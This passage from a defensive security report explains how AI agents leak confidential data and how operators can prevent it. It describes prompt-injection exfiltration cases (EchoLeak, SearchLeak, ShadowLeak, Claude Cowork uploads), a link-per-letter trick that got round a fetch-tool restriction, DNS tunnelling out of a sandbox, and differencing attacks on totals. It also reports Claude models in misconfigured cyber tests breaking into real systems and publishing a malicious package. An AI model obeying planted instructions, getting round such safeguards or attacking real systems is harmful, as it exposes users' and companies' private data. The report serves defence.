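Saved memory needs particular care because it can undo the division into sessions. Suppose the research session reads the valuation in the buyer's draft and a hidden instruction in a contract. The session has no tool for posting to the seller, so the instruction makes it save the valuation as a note. The next morning, the question session, which can post questions to the seller, starts with an empty input and loads the saved notes. It now has both the valuation and a way to send it, which neither session would have had without the shared memory.

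Memory can also carry the hidden instruction into every later session, and deleting the contract wouldn't remove it.

The simplest fix is to let a session that reads untrusted text load memories but not save any. The lawyer can write down the few notes worth keeping, such as her preferred report format, herself. If that is too inconvenient, each kind of session needs its own memory, and the software should record which documents a session had read before it saved each note. The operator can then delete every note that a malicious contract may have influenced.

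Memory also brings private data into sessions that would otherwise contain none. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude chat application to reveal a user's name, home city and employer without the user having to open a confidential file. The details came from the application's memory of earlier conversations.

Claude's tool for fetching web pages was designed to stop the model from making up a web address with a secret in it. The tool accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. Paul got around this by building a site whose pages had one link for each letter, so Claude could spell out a secret, such as a surname, by following one link per letter. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched.

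### EchoLeak and images that load by themselves

An assistant with no web tool can still cause a web request, because its answer appears in a program that loads images automatically. EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, used this behaviour in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

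1. An outsider sends an employee an e-mail with instructions that read like ordinary business text, which gets them past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter removes outside links, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
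4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which means sending the address, and the details in it, to another computer. Nobody has to click.
5. The page accepts images only from approved sites. One of them is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so it passes the request on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before publication, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

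In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had blocked leaks through images with fixed rules, which don't depend on a model's judgement, and had looked for variants of the attack. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a variant against Copilot's enterprise search. It began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot took the search text in the link as instructions. Microsoft's software disabled images in the answer only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had loaded the image. This time the approved site that relayed the request was Bing, whose image search fetches outside addresses.

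Microsoft has patched that flaw (CVE-2026-42824) too, and in August 2026 it patched another Copilot leak that started from a crafted link, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). A fixed rule gives a guarantee only for the routes and moments it covers.

A data room can easily avoid all of these attacks, because answers about contracts don't need images from the internet. The program that displays the answers can show them as plain text from the first word, with no images and no clickable links except to documents in the room.

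### E-mail, packages, lookups and uploads

Blocking images leaves several other routes, and some of them look internal or harmless.

E-mail is the most obvious outbound channel, and many operators would let an agent write only to its own user. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office agent, could e-mail its user without approval, but the messages could contain images from outside servers that loaded when the user opened the message. Willison explains that an attacker could use these images to obtain download links for the user's files, and that the links worked without a password.

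An agent that writes R or Python programs also needs packages, which are ready-made code shared through public registries. A download request reveals little beyond the package's name, but the package may contain hostile code that runs inside the environment. Public registries also accept uploads, which could carry data out. The operator can copy approved packages to an internal server and block the public registries.

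Data can also leak through name lookups, which are easier to overlook. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). If no nearby server has the address, the query goes to a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data inside the name being looked up, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

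BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that DNS lookups could leave the sandbox of an AWS service that runs programs for AI agents. AWS had advertised the sandbox mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". The researchers used the lookups to send commands in and to take out test customer records that the service had permission to read. Each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded data, or about 45 characters of plain text. At that rate, a table with 30 characters for each of 1,200 customers would take 800 lookups.

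BeyondTrust reported the flaw in September 2025. AWS installed a fix in November and withdrew it, then decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the route in April 2026, a month after the researchers went public. Customers who trusted the name "sandbox" were exposed during those months.

Data can also leak through approved sites. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, another office agent, runs its programs in a sandbox that blocks nearly every site but has to allow Anthropic's own. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a January 2026 test in which a document's hidden instructions included the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. The agent uploaded a confidential loan document to the attacker's account without asking anyone. PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, a small model, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate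 test. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the sandbox.

Willison has collected similar cases. The e-mail program Superhuman allowed images from a Google address. Google Forms stores whatever is in a request to that address, so an attacker's form could collect a user's e-mails. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a default approved list that included a site designed to record incoming requests. Salesforce's approved list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it and received customer data. Superhuman and Salesforce have fixed their flaws.

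### What network controls miss

Operators have four main ways to control these routes.

| Control | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by default | A firewall refuses every outbound connection that no rule allows | Writes inside the environment, requests from the user's browser, and lookups that take another path |
| Destination allowlist | Software permits connections only to named sites | Approved sites that store uploads or fetch other addresses, and domains that change owner |
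| Proxy | All requests go through a server that checks them | Data disguised as an ordinary request, encrypted contents it can't open, and traffic that goes round it |
| Sandbox | An isolated machine limits the files, programs and connections open to the agent's code | Anything the settings leave open, and flaws in the sandbox software |

The controls work best together. The sandbox for the buyer's assistant could reach only the proxy, and the proxy would allow connections only to the data room and the model's service. The proxy would also hold the access key for the model's service, attach it to each request and reject any request that arrives with a different key, so an attacker's key would be useless. The operator can also run a DNS server that resolves only those two destinations and never forwards queries.

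Before approving any other site, the operator should check whether a stranger can open an account there and whether the site will fetch a URL someone gives it. If either is true, approving the whole site would let data leak through it, so the proxy has to restrict requests to a particular account or type of request.

These controls have to be in place where the agent runs. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an e-mail made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from the user's inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's own computers, so it might never appear in the customer's logs. A buyer who uses a hosted agent depends on the supplier's controls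 on outbound connections and should ask to see the list of permitted destinations.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

A firewall setting can be wrong for months without anyone noticing, because an agent with a connection it shouldn't have still does its ordinary work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them online.

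The first incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. It had found the other three in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

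In the case Anthropic considers the most serious of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package in about an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up for the incidents, because the models repeatedly described the systems they attacked as part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

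These models had orders to break into something and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a data room assistant has no reason to publish software. The failed isolation is more relevant to data rooms. Everyone involved believed the machines were offline, and the model was told they were, but nobody had adequately checked. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

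Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of protection. The company now asks its partners to run cyber tests without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's own service, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that there is none, because a false claim gives the model a reason to misinterpret what it finds.

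The operator of a data room can run the same kind of check with dummy data before the real documents arrive. From inside the sandbox, the operator tries a web request, a name lookup, a package download and an upload with an outside account's key, all directed at servers and accounts it controls, and then checks whether anything arrived. An error message inside the sandbox is weak evidence that a connection was blocked. In BeyondTrust's first test on AWS, the command appeared to fail, but the lookup had already reached the researchers' server. The check is worth repeating after every network change, because a temporary rule for a software update can reopen a route.

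### Making room for necessary writes

The buyer's assistant needs some write access to draft the report or ask about the missing annex. A staging area provides this at little risk. It is a folder, table or queue where the AI system can write but only its user can read. A person reviews the contents, then separate software moves the approved text to its destination.

In Microsoft's Outlook, Copilot can draft an e-mail, but the user has to approve the text and send the message. Microsoft acknowledges that this is inconvenient but calls the pattern very effective against leaks and unintended actions. In the data room, the question session could put its questions in a queue, and the lawyer could post them from a page that the model can't access. The session then wouldn't need a posting tool. The clean team's draft folder already serves the same purpose for the report.

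A staging area is safe only if people can view the drafts in it without leaking data. The messages that Copilot Cowork sent to its own user were a kind of staged draft, and they leaked data when the user opened them. The queue page should therefore show plain text, like the answer page. Other sessions shouldn't load staged drafts automatically, since a draft may contain an instruction from a contract.

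When a task requires changes to a database, the agent can work on a copy. Suppose the seller wants an agent to merge duplicate customer names in the price table before the room opens. The operator copies the table and gives the agent permission to write only to the copy. When the agent finishes, software lists the rows that differ, perhaps 40 of the 1,200. A person checks them, and if the changes are correct, a separate program applies them to the original. Otherwise, the operator deletes the copy.

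Supabase has a similar experimental feature called branches. A branch starts from the production database's migrations, the scripts that define its structure, and merging carries migrations back. Branches therefore suit a change to a table's layout better than a correction to the prices in it. The connector includes a tool for merging a branch into production, which the agent shouldn't have because merging changes the real database.

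Having the agent edit a copy of the price table makes its mistakes reversible, but it doesn't make it possible to undo a disclosure of the prices. The copy therefore needs the same read permissions as the original, and the agent needs the same network restrictions as any other session that can see the prices.

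## Limiting what repeated queries reveal

An AI system with no way to write to shared stores or reach the internet still answers its user's questions, and a series of permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose the seller lets the deal team's assistant report total payments for any group of at least ten customers. The buyer's sales manager asks what the 12 customers in the northern region pay in a year, and the assistant reports 8.40 million. He then asks how much of that would remain if Northgate cancelled. The assistant adds up the other 11 customers and reports 7.65 million. He can now work out what Northgate pays:

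8.40 million − 7.65 million = 0.75 million

Someone can learn about one person or company by subtracting one permitted total from another, which statisticians call differencing. AWS's *Considerations and limitations* gives the example of a sales department whose salaries total 1,000,000 with Jane and 950,000 without her, so she must earn 50,000. Differencing can work even when both groups have more than ten members, nobody has hidden an instruction in a document, and the assistant has broken no rule.

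Queries can reveal a customer's payments without naming the customer. If only one northern customer signed its contract in 2019, the total for contracts signed before 2020 exceeds the total for those signed before 2019 by that customer's payments. Asking the same question before and after a new customer joins has the same effect. An agent could work out every northern customer's payments in seconds with only 12 queries, one for the whole group and 11 that each leave out a different customer. Subtracting those 11 customers' payments from the group total gives the twelfth customer's.

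### Rules for a single total

Statistical offices have rules for deciding when a total would reveal too much about one contributor. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written by Linehan and Dineen for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, lists three of these rules. In the table, *N* contributors have amounts *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_N, from largest to smallest, and *X* is their total. The office sets the values of *m*, *n*, *k* and *p*.

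| Rule | Suppress the total if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | *N* < *m* | Too few contributors for one to be lost among the rest |
| Dominance | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X* | A few large contributors make up nearly the whole total |
| p% | *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁ | The second-largest contributor could estimate the largest too closely |

Suppose three customers pay 600, 300 and 40, and *p* is 10. The rule suppresses the total because the payments other than the two largest come to 40, which is less than 10% of the largest payment, or 60. If the office published the total of 940, the customer that pays 300 could subtract its own payment and conclude that the largest customer pays at most 640, which is within 7% of the actual amount. The sales manager could do the same if he already knew what the second customer pays, perhaps because it also buys from his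 company. A dominance rule with *n* = 2 and *k* = 90 would also suppress this total, since the two largest payments make up 96% of it.

These rules have different versions, so an operator should find out which one its software applies. For example, *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a p% rule that counts only what remains after the three largest contributors.

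The software also has to count only the people whose data affects the answer. AWS's *Minimum aggregation thresholds* warns about sums that contain a condition, such as one that treats a salary as zero unless the person lives in a certain postcode. The query meets the threshold because the whole table is in the group, but the answer covers only the people in that postcode. By default, AWS accepts only plain columns inside a sum. It also doesn't return a minimum, maximum or median under this rule, because each is a value from a single row.

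Suppressing one figure in a table may not hide it. If the seller publishes the national total and the totals for three of the four regions, leaving out the north, a reader can work out the north's total by subtraction. The seller has to suppress a second region as well.

None of these rules prevents the sales manager's subtraction, because they test each total separately. If the northern customers pay roughly similar amounts, both of his totals pass all three rules. The toolkit that Preen and colleagues built for trusted research environments also checks each result separately, as the researcher produces it. It doesn't yet compare tables, partly because that would require finding all the other relevant results, and partly because research environments often lack clear rules for such comparisons.

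### Comparing a new answer with earlier ones

Ads Data Hub, Google's service for analysing advertising data, can compare a new result with earlier ones. Google's *Difference checks* gives the example of a campaign with 400 users in one result and 401 in the next. The software drops that row from the second result because it differs by a single user. If the total for the whole result is too close to an earlier one, such as 1,769 users after 1,767, it drops every row. It also compares which users are in each group, so two groups of 400 different people can both pass.

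Difference checks would have stopped the sales manager, but they also block many legitimate queries. Each query must differ from the ones before it, and a small update to the data can make a routine weekly report fail. Google now describes difference checks as a legacy option that often removes data unpredictably. An agent that runs many similar queries would lose more and more rows.

A simpler control limits the number of queries. In October 2025, AWS added data access budgets, which cap how many times anyone can analyse a table per day, week or month, or over its lifetime (AWS, 2025). The cap makes it harder to extract a whole table, but it does little for Northgate because differencing needs only two queries.

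### Adding noise to the answers

Another approach makes every answer slightly wrong. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the answers. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two databases that differ only in one person's records, and let *M* be software that adds random noise to its answers. Ecoffet, Rehn-Sonigo and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems*, give the standard definition. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

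Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a shopper's presence in the data can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. δ (delta) allows a tiny probability that more leaks out. The simplest version sets δ to zero.

For a count, the software can meet this limit by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of adding *z* is

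*f*(*z*) = (1/2*b*) × e^(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* = sensitivity/ε

Sensitivity is the most one person can change the true answer. One shopper can change a count by 1, so with ε = 0.1 the scale *b* is 10. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 × 10, or about 14.

Suppose 4,000 of the newspaper's subscribers bought the product it advertised for the grocery store. An error of 14 in that count hardly matters to the store. But if someone counts the buyers with and without one particular subscriber and subtracts, the noise in the two answers combines to a standard deviation of 20, which hides the difference of 1 that would show whether that subscriber bought the product.

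Noise works much less well for the price table. If no customer pays more than 1 million, the sensitivity of a total is 1 million, and ε = 0.1 gives noise with a standard deviation of about 14 million. The true total for the northern customers is 8.40 million, so the answer would be useless. If all 1,200 customers pay an average of 0.7 million each, their total is 840 million, and the same standard deviation is less than 2% of it. Differential privacy therefore suits a clean room with thousands of shoppers better than a company sale with a dozen customers in a region.

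### Why noise needs a budget

If each answer has independent noise, anyone who can repeat a query can reduce the noise by averaging the answers. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so averaging 100 cuts it from about 14 to 1.4, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to 0.14, which is enough to tell 4,000 buyers from 4,001.

Averaging the answers to a repeated query can cancel out the noise added to protect privacy. To show how LiveRamp's noise settings work, its *Privacy-Preserving Techniques and Clean Room Results* lists statistics for a million noisy versions of the number 14,237. At the highest setting, single answers ranged from 1,648 to 29,134, but their average was 14,237.59. LiveRamp tells customers that rerunning a query produces a different result and that they must allow for the number of runs.

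A privacy budget prevents averaging by capping the total information about any individual that a series of noisy answers may reveal. In the simplest form of accounting, the privacy losses add up:

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ ≤ budget

With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per query, the software answers ten queries and refuses the eleventh. One person's data can then make any combination of the ten answers at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Without a budget, a hundred queries would have a total loss of 10, which would raise that limit to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The owner could fit 100 queries within the budget by cutting the loss per query to 0.01, but the typical error of each count would rise to about 141.

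The software could also give the same noisy answer whenever someone repeats a question. This stops the simplest way of averaging out the noise, but the software has to recognise that two questions are the same. If a model asks for buyers "aged 18 to 34" and then for adult buyers "under 35", software that compares only the wording would add fresh noise to the second answer.

### What changes when agents ask the questions

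An analyst with only ten queries would plan them carefully, but an agent that has to explain why sales fell might count buyers by week, city and age band, hit an error and run the counts again. It could use up the whole budget before it had an answer, even if nobody was trying to learn about an individual. Snowflake's *Adjust privacy controls* explains that each aggregate in a query uses some of the budget, so a query that returns both a count and an average draws on it twice. Snowflake has a function that estimates how many aggregates remain, and an operator could have the agent call it before planning its work.

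Agents also keep earlier answers in their input and may combine them to answer a new question. If the sales manager asks which customers matter most in the north, the assistant might subtract one earlier answer from another to tell him. Each query looks harmless in the log, and the forbidden figure first appears in the reply.

Several agents can also pool their answers. One assistant might ask for the northern total and a colleague's assistant for the total without Northgate. Neither can work out Northgate's payments alone, but a third agent that reads both reports can. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage and cite an experiment in which harmless contributions from cooperating agents added up to a privacy violation. In their comparison of protections, access control doesn't address the problem at all, because every agent is entitled to what it receives.

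A recommended defense is information-flow control, the approach behind FIDES. If every total from the price table kept the table's "clean team only" label, the software could stop all of them from reaching the sales manager. But the seller wants the deal team to see some totals, so it has to remove the label from those. The labels then can't stop someone from subtracting one released total from another to work out a price, so someone still has to decide which totals are safe to release together.

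A privacy budget covers only the answers it counts. Suppose a board paper in the data room shows that Northgate accounts for 9% of northern revenue. An assistant that reads the paper needs only one permitted answer, the northern revenue total, to estimate Northgate's payments at 0.756 million, very close to the true figure. Lahjouji and Colaco describe combining privacy budgets, access control and protections on document searches into one guarantee as an unsolved problem.

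### Who should share a budget

Because answers can be pooled, it matters whose queries count towards the same budget.

| One budget for each | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | What one person and that person's agents can learn | Users can pool their answers |
| Project | What everyone on a project can learn together | Two projects can study the same people |
| Dataset | What everyone can learn from the data | Early users can leave nothing for later ones |

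If five users each have a budget of 1 and share their answers, the total privacy loss can reach 5, which raises the factor in the definition from 2.7 to about 148. Giving every agent session its own budget would be worse, because a user could start a new session whenever the budget ran out.

A budget for the whole dataset gives the strongest protection, but one careless agent can use it up quickly. The data owner can therefore divide it among projects. With a budget of 1, two projects could each get 0.5, enough for five queries that use 0.1 each. Each session within a project could have a smaller allowance so that one agent can't use up the project's share. Software should deduct every query from the session, project and dataset budgets.

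This still assumes the owner knows about every copy of the data. If the grocery store loads the same sales records into clean rooms with two newspapers, each room may keep its own account that leaves out what the other has revealed.

### What clean-room products enforce

| Product | Minimum group size | Noise | Limit on repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Clean Rooms | Data owner sets it, from 2 to 100,000 | Optional, but not together with a minimum | One privacy budget per collaboration |
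| Snowflake | Data owner sets it | On tables with a privacy policy | Separate privacy budgets for each customer account |
| Google BigQuery | Data owner sets it | Under a differential privacy rule | One privacy budget per shared view |
| Google Ads Data Hub | About 20 users with noise, or 50 with difference checks | An alternative to difference checks | A cap on how often a customer can access the same data |
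| LiveRamp | Applies if the query's author ticks a box | Applies if the query's author ticks a box | The customer has to allow for the number of runs |

Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* also gives a lower minimum, about ten users, for queries that use only clicks and purchases.

On AWS, all protected tables in a collaboration share one privacy budget, which makes sense because the same person may appear in several of them. According to AWS, the member that receives the results can't use differential privacy on its own tables, and queries can't join tables from two providers if both have it turned on.

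Snowflake's arrangement is weaker against customers who pool their answers. According to Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets*, the company adds up privacy losses separately for each customer account, even when the budgets have the same name. Two companies that share their answers can therefore learn more than either budget allows. On BigQuery, the budget belongs to a view, so an owner that publishes two views of the same table gives out two budgets.

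AWS advises data owners to assume that the person running the queries and the other data providers are working together to extract individual records. That assumption seems sensible as clean rooms gain more members. Snowflake, for example, now lets several organisations contribute and analyse data in one room.

A budget also protects less if it keeps resetting. Snowflake resets budgets every week by default, so a weekly limit of 1 allows a total privacy loss of 52 over a year. Budgets reset because new data keeps arriving, and analysts have learned nothing about it yet. For data that stays the same, such as the price table, the budget should never reset. AWS offers a monthly refresh, but its *Differential privacy policy* warns that repeated queries across refreshes can reveal any amount of information about the same rows.

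Differential privacy limits can be very loose. AWS allows whole-number privacy budgets from 1 to 20, according to its reference page *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput*. At 20, the formal guarantee allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 485 million, which is almost no protection, although a real attacker may learn much less than this worst case suggests. Google Cloud accepts budgets as high as 10¹⁵ on BigQuery.

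Snowflake acknowledges that academics use stricter settings than its defaults. It argues that real attacks are less effective than theoretical ones, and that customers won't attack valuable data because they could lose access to it. The second argument is much less convincing for an AI agent, which has no access of its own to lose and may ask damaging questions by accident or because of a hidden instruction.

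Some settings also fail without an obvious sign. Differential privacy in Snowflake's clean rooms depends on a background task, which a customer can suspend to save money. Snowflake warns that if someone later turns differential privacy on without restarting the task, it "will appear to work, but will no longer be secure". On LiveRamp, an agent that writes its own queries could leave the boxes for noise and minimum group size unticked. The data owner can instead set the minimum group size as a rule on the dataset, so that it doesn't depend on whoever writes the query.

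### The FTC's warning and the suppliers' replies

The main point of a November 2024 warning from FTC staff was that clean rooms don't protect privacy automatically, because companies have to deliberately configure each restriction. Many services give both parties full access to all the data by default, the staff wrote. They added that a clean room creates another place from which data can leak, and that using one doesn't excuse a disclosure that would otherwise be illegal. The staff also recognised potential benefits, according to *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises* (2024), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

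Suppliers partly agreed. Matt Karasick of LiveRamp told AdExchanger that a clean room is not "a guarantee of anything" by itself. But he said a company that uses one properly has an audit trail to prove the software enforced its policies. He objected to the FTC's description of clean rooms as a way to share data, because they can keep every individual record hidden. Lauren Wetzel, the head of InfoSum, argued that many products misuse the name and that a true clean room has its privacy protections on by default. Vlad Stesin of Optable said clean rooms can be complicated and hard to use, and that companies shouldn't treat them as a crutch.

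The suppliers' own documentation mostly supports the FTC. Full access isn't always the default, since AWS blocks all queries on a table that has no rule. But by Wetzel's standard, a product that adds noise only when someone ticks a box would hardly count as a clean room. Karasick's audit trail helps find a query that broke a policy, but it would show both of the sales manager's queries as compliant, so somebody has to compare the queries with each other to detect differencing.

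### How well query-sanitising systems cope with real questions

Researchers have built systems that accept ordinary SQL and protect the answers automatically, which would suit an agent that writes its own queries. In October 2025, Ecoffet and colleagues classified nine of them and found that none covered every kind of query. They could test only Chorus, Qrlew and DOP-SQL; most of the others were abandoned, faulty or not publicly available.

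The researchers tested the systems on TPC-H, a standard database benchmark with about 8 million rows of simulated sales records and 22 business questions. DOP-SQL could answer one of the questions, and the other systems could answer none. The researchers ruled out ten questions because they ask for raw data and nine because they contain nested queries. The systems also failed on one question that asks for several statistics at once and another that groups the results in several ways.

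The researchers then wrote simpler queries and ran each one 25 times. Chorus was the most accurate but could answer only counting queries. DOP-SQL handled more kinds of query and was more accurate than Qrlew on sums. Qrlew took about ten seconds for every query, however simple. DOP-SQL and Qrlew added a lot of noise when a query combined tables, because one customer may have many orders and so can greatly change the answer.

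Some of the answers were wrong. When the researchers asked how many different countries had placed an order, Qrlew and DOP-SQL ignored the word "different" and counted duplicates. The researchers think both systems should have refused to answer. An agent would probably pass the number on, since it doesn't look like an error.

The study gives no evidence about repeated queries, because the researchers gave each query a fresh privacy budget. It does suggest that an agent shouldn't write free-form SQL against one of these systems. A few templates for simple counts and sums would avoid most of the failures, and the operator could work out the privacy loss of each template in advance.

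### Releasing a fixed set of totals

One of the nine systems, PrivateSQL, creates noisy summaries of the data once and answers every later query from them without going back to the original records. Users can then ask as many questions as they like without further privacy loss. The researchers couldn't test it because it has no public implementation.

The seller can do something similar for the price table, which has too few customers for noise to work. Outside counsel chooses perhaps 20 totals that the deal team needs, such as revenue by region and contract length. Software applies the three rules for single totals and checks whether anyone could recover a customer's payments by adding or subtracting them. The approved totals go into a separate table, which is the only one the deal team's assistant can read.

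A hundred reworded questions, or five agents that share their answers, then reveal nothing about the price table beyond the 20 totals. The sales manager can still learn that the northern customers pay 8.40 million. If he asks for the total without Northgate, the assistant has no figure to give him. Counsel would have to compare any new total with the 20 already released before adding it.

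## Reviewing outputs before they leave

Counsel can approve 20 totals once and let the assistant reuse them, but most work produces new results. The clean team's lawyer has to send the deal team a written report, and researchers in a trusted research environment want to take out tables, charts, programs and sometimes trained models. Each of these needs an output review, in which people, software or both check the result before it may leave the environment.

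### The procedure in a trusted research environment

Suppose an agent has analysed whether a blood-pressure drug makes elderly patients fall more often, and the researcher wants to publish a table of falls by age group. The review has five steps:

1. Request. The researcher chooses the results to submit, gives the number of patients behind each figure and confirms that the work belongs to the approved project.
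2. File scan. Software checks that the file is really of the type its name claims, that the environment allows that type, and that it contains no embedded files.
3. Rule check. Software or a checker applies numerical tests, such as a minimum number of patients in each cell.
4. Human decision. A trained checker approves the table, rejects it or asks for changes. If the first checker approves it, a second one looks at it too.
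5. Release and record. Software releases the approved file and records the decision.

Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) recommend this order for the two checkers in *Setting up output checking processes*, but warn that the second may trust the first too much. They also advise researchers to submit only their statistics, because checking a whole paper takes much longer. According to SATRE's *Output Management*, part of a specification for research environments, the record should show what left, when and on whose authority.

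Software has to enforce the review steps. *The challenges of replication* describes a Manchester environment where a second analyst had to check results before export, but only the researchers' training stopped them from skipping the check. The environment's next version will enforce it with technical controls. An agent that can copy files may not have been given such a rule, or may follow an instruction to ignore it.

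The approver should also be independent of the project. In *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, a platform for building research environments on public clouds, the project's chief investigator usually appoints the person who approves its exports. ERICA keeps a copy of every exported file, which would help establish what had leaked. It also requires the user to declare that the results do not identify anyone. A person should make that declaration, because an agent cannot be held accountable for it.

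Checkers have to consider that an agent may have deliberately hidden data in its file. Green and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that researchers don't do this. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that researchers have little reason to smuggle data out because they can already see it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that has obeyed an instruction hidden in a patient's notes, because the attacker who wrote the instruction can't see the records.

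### Approving a clean-team report

A clean team can use the same five steps, with outside counsel making the decision. The lawyer submits her report with a list of the contracts and tables behind it. Software removes comments, earlier versions and hidden worksheets, then searches for customers' names and prices. It also compares every figure with the totals counsel has already released. Counsel reads the whole report, including the charts, and considers what a sales manager could learn from it. Software releases only the version counsel approved and records the approval.

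Any later edit has to restart the review. Software can enforce this by checking the file's hash before release.

The seller may want to approve the report too. Green and colleagues advise data services to settle in advance whether an outside reviewer can block a release or only comment, what the reviewer is checking for and how long the check may take. The seller has a good case for being able to block a release, because the prices are its own. But the seller's counsel should see only the passages based on the seller's data, as the rest of the report may reveal what the buyer thinks the company is worth.

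### Fixed rules or judgement

Some environments apply fixed rules without exceptions. Most in the UK use a principles-based approach, in which checkers start from similar rules but can allow exceptions. Preen and colleagues show why exceptions are useful. A zero in a table can reveal that nobody in a region earned more than a certain amount, but a zero for cancer of an organ among people born without that organ reveals nothing. A fixed rule against zeros would block both tables.

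To get an exception, a researcher has to show that the result discloses nothing sensitive, that it is important and that the case is unusual. The checker decides whether to grant the exception. Green and colleagues say that services with fixed rules all allow informal exceptions, so an open procedure for exceptions is fairer.

Fixed rules are safer for requests from an agent. A model can write a persuasive case for any exception and easily submit a hundred such requests, so only a person should be able to ask for one. In a clean team, counsel has to judge each summary anyway, but fixed rules can reject summaries with obvious problems, such as a unit price beside a customer's name, before counsel reads them.

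### What SACRO automates

Preen and colleagues built SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), a free toolkit for testing research results. The researcher adds the prefix "acro" to an ordinary command for a table or regression. The software runs the analysis, tests the result and gives the reason for any failure. By default, each table cell must contain at least ten people, and a regression must have at least ten more observations than coefficients. The software also applies the dominance and p% rules to totals. It can blank out failing cells, and it writes a report that the checkers open in a separate viewer.

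A "pass" means only that the result has met these minimum tests. Researchers can add text, programs and images to the package, but SACRO only marks them for a person to check. If an agent writes a two-page summary of a table, SACRO tests the table but leaves the summary for a person to check.

An agent could also keep regrouping the patients until a table passes. Because SACRO doesn't check for differencing, the checkers should see the failed attempts as well as the final table.

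There is little evidence on SACRO's accuracy. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a report from the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland, which tried the toolkit on files from past projects. The haven found SACRO as accurate as a human checker but gave no error rates. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) calls for environments to monitor the errors of both people and software, which would provide those rates.

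### Three near-misses in Birmingham

*Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) describes three requests at PIONEER, a research environment for acute care data at University Hospitals Birmingham. In each case, staff stopped patients' data from leaving inside ordinary research files. To publish the cases safely, the paper uses similar files built from the ages, ethnic groups and vital signs of 200 invented patients.

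In one case, a researcher who wanted to take out an AI model's performance figures had saved them with pickle, a Python format that stores objects from the computer's memory. The file also contained the table of patients used to train the model. The table was easy to recognise once a checker had loaded the file into Python.

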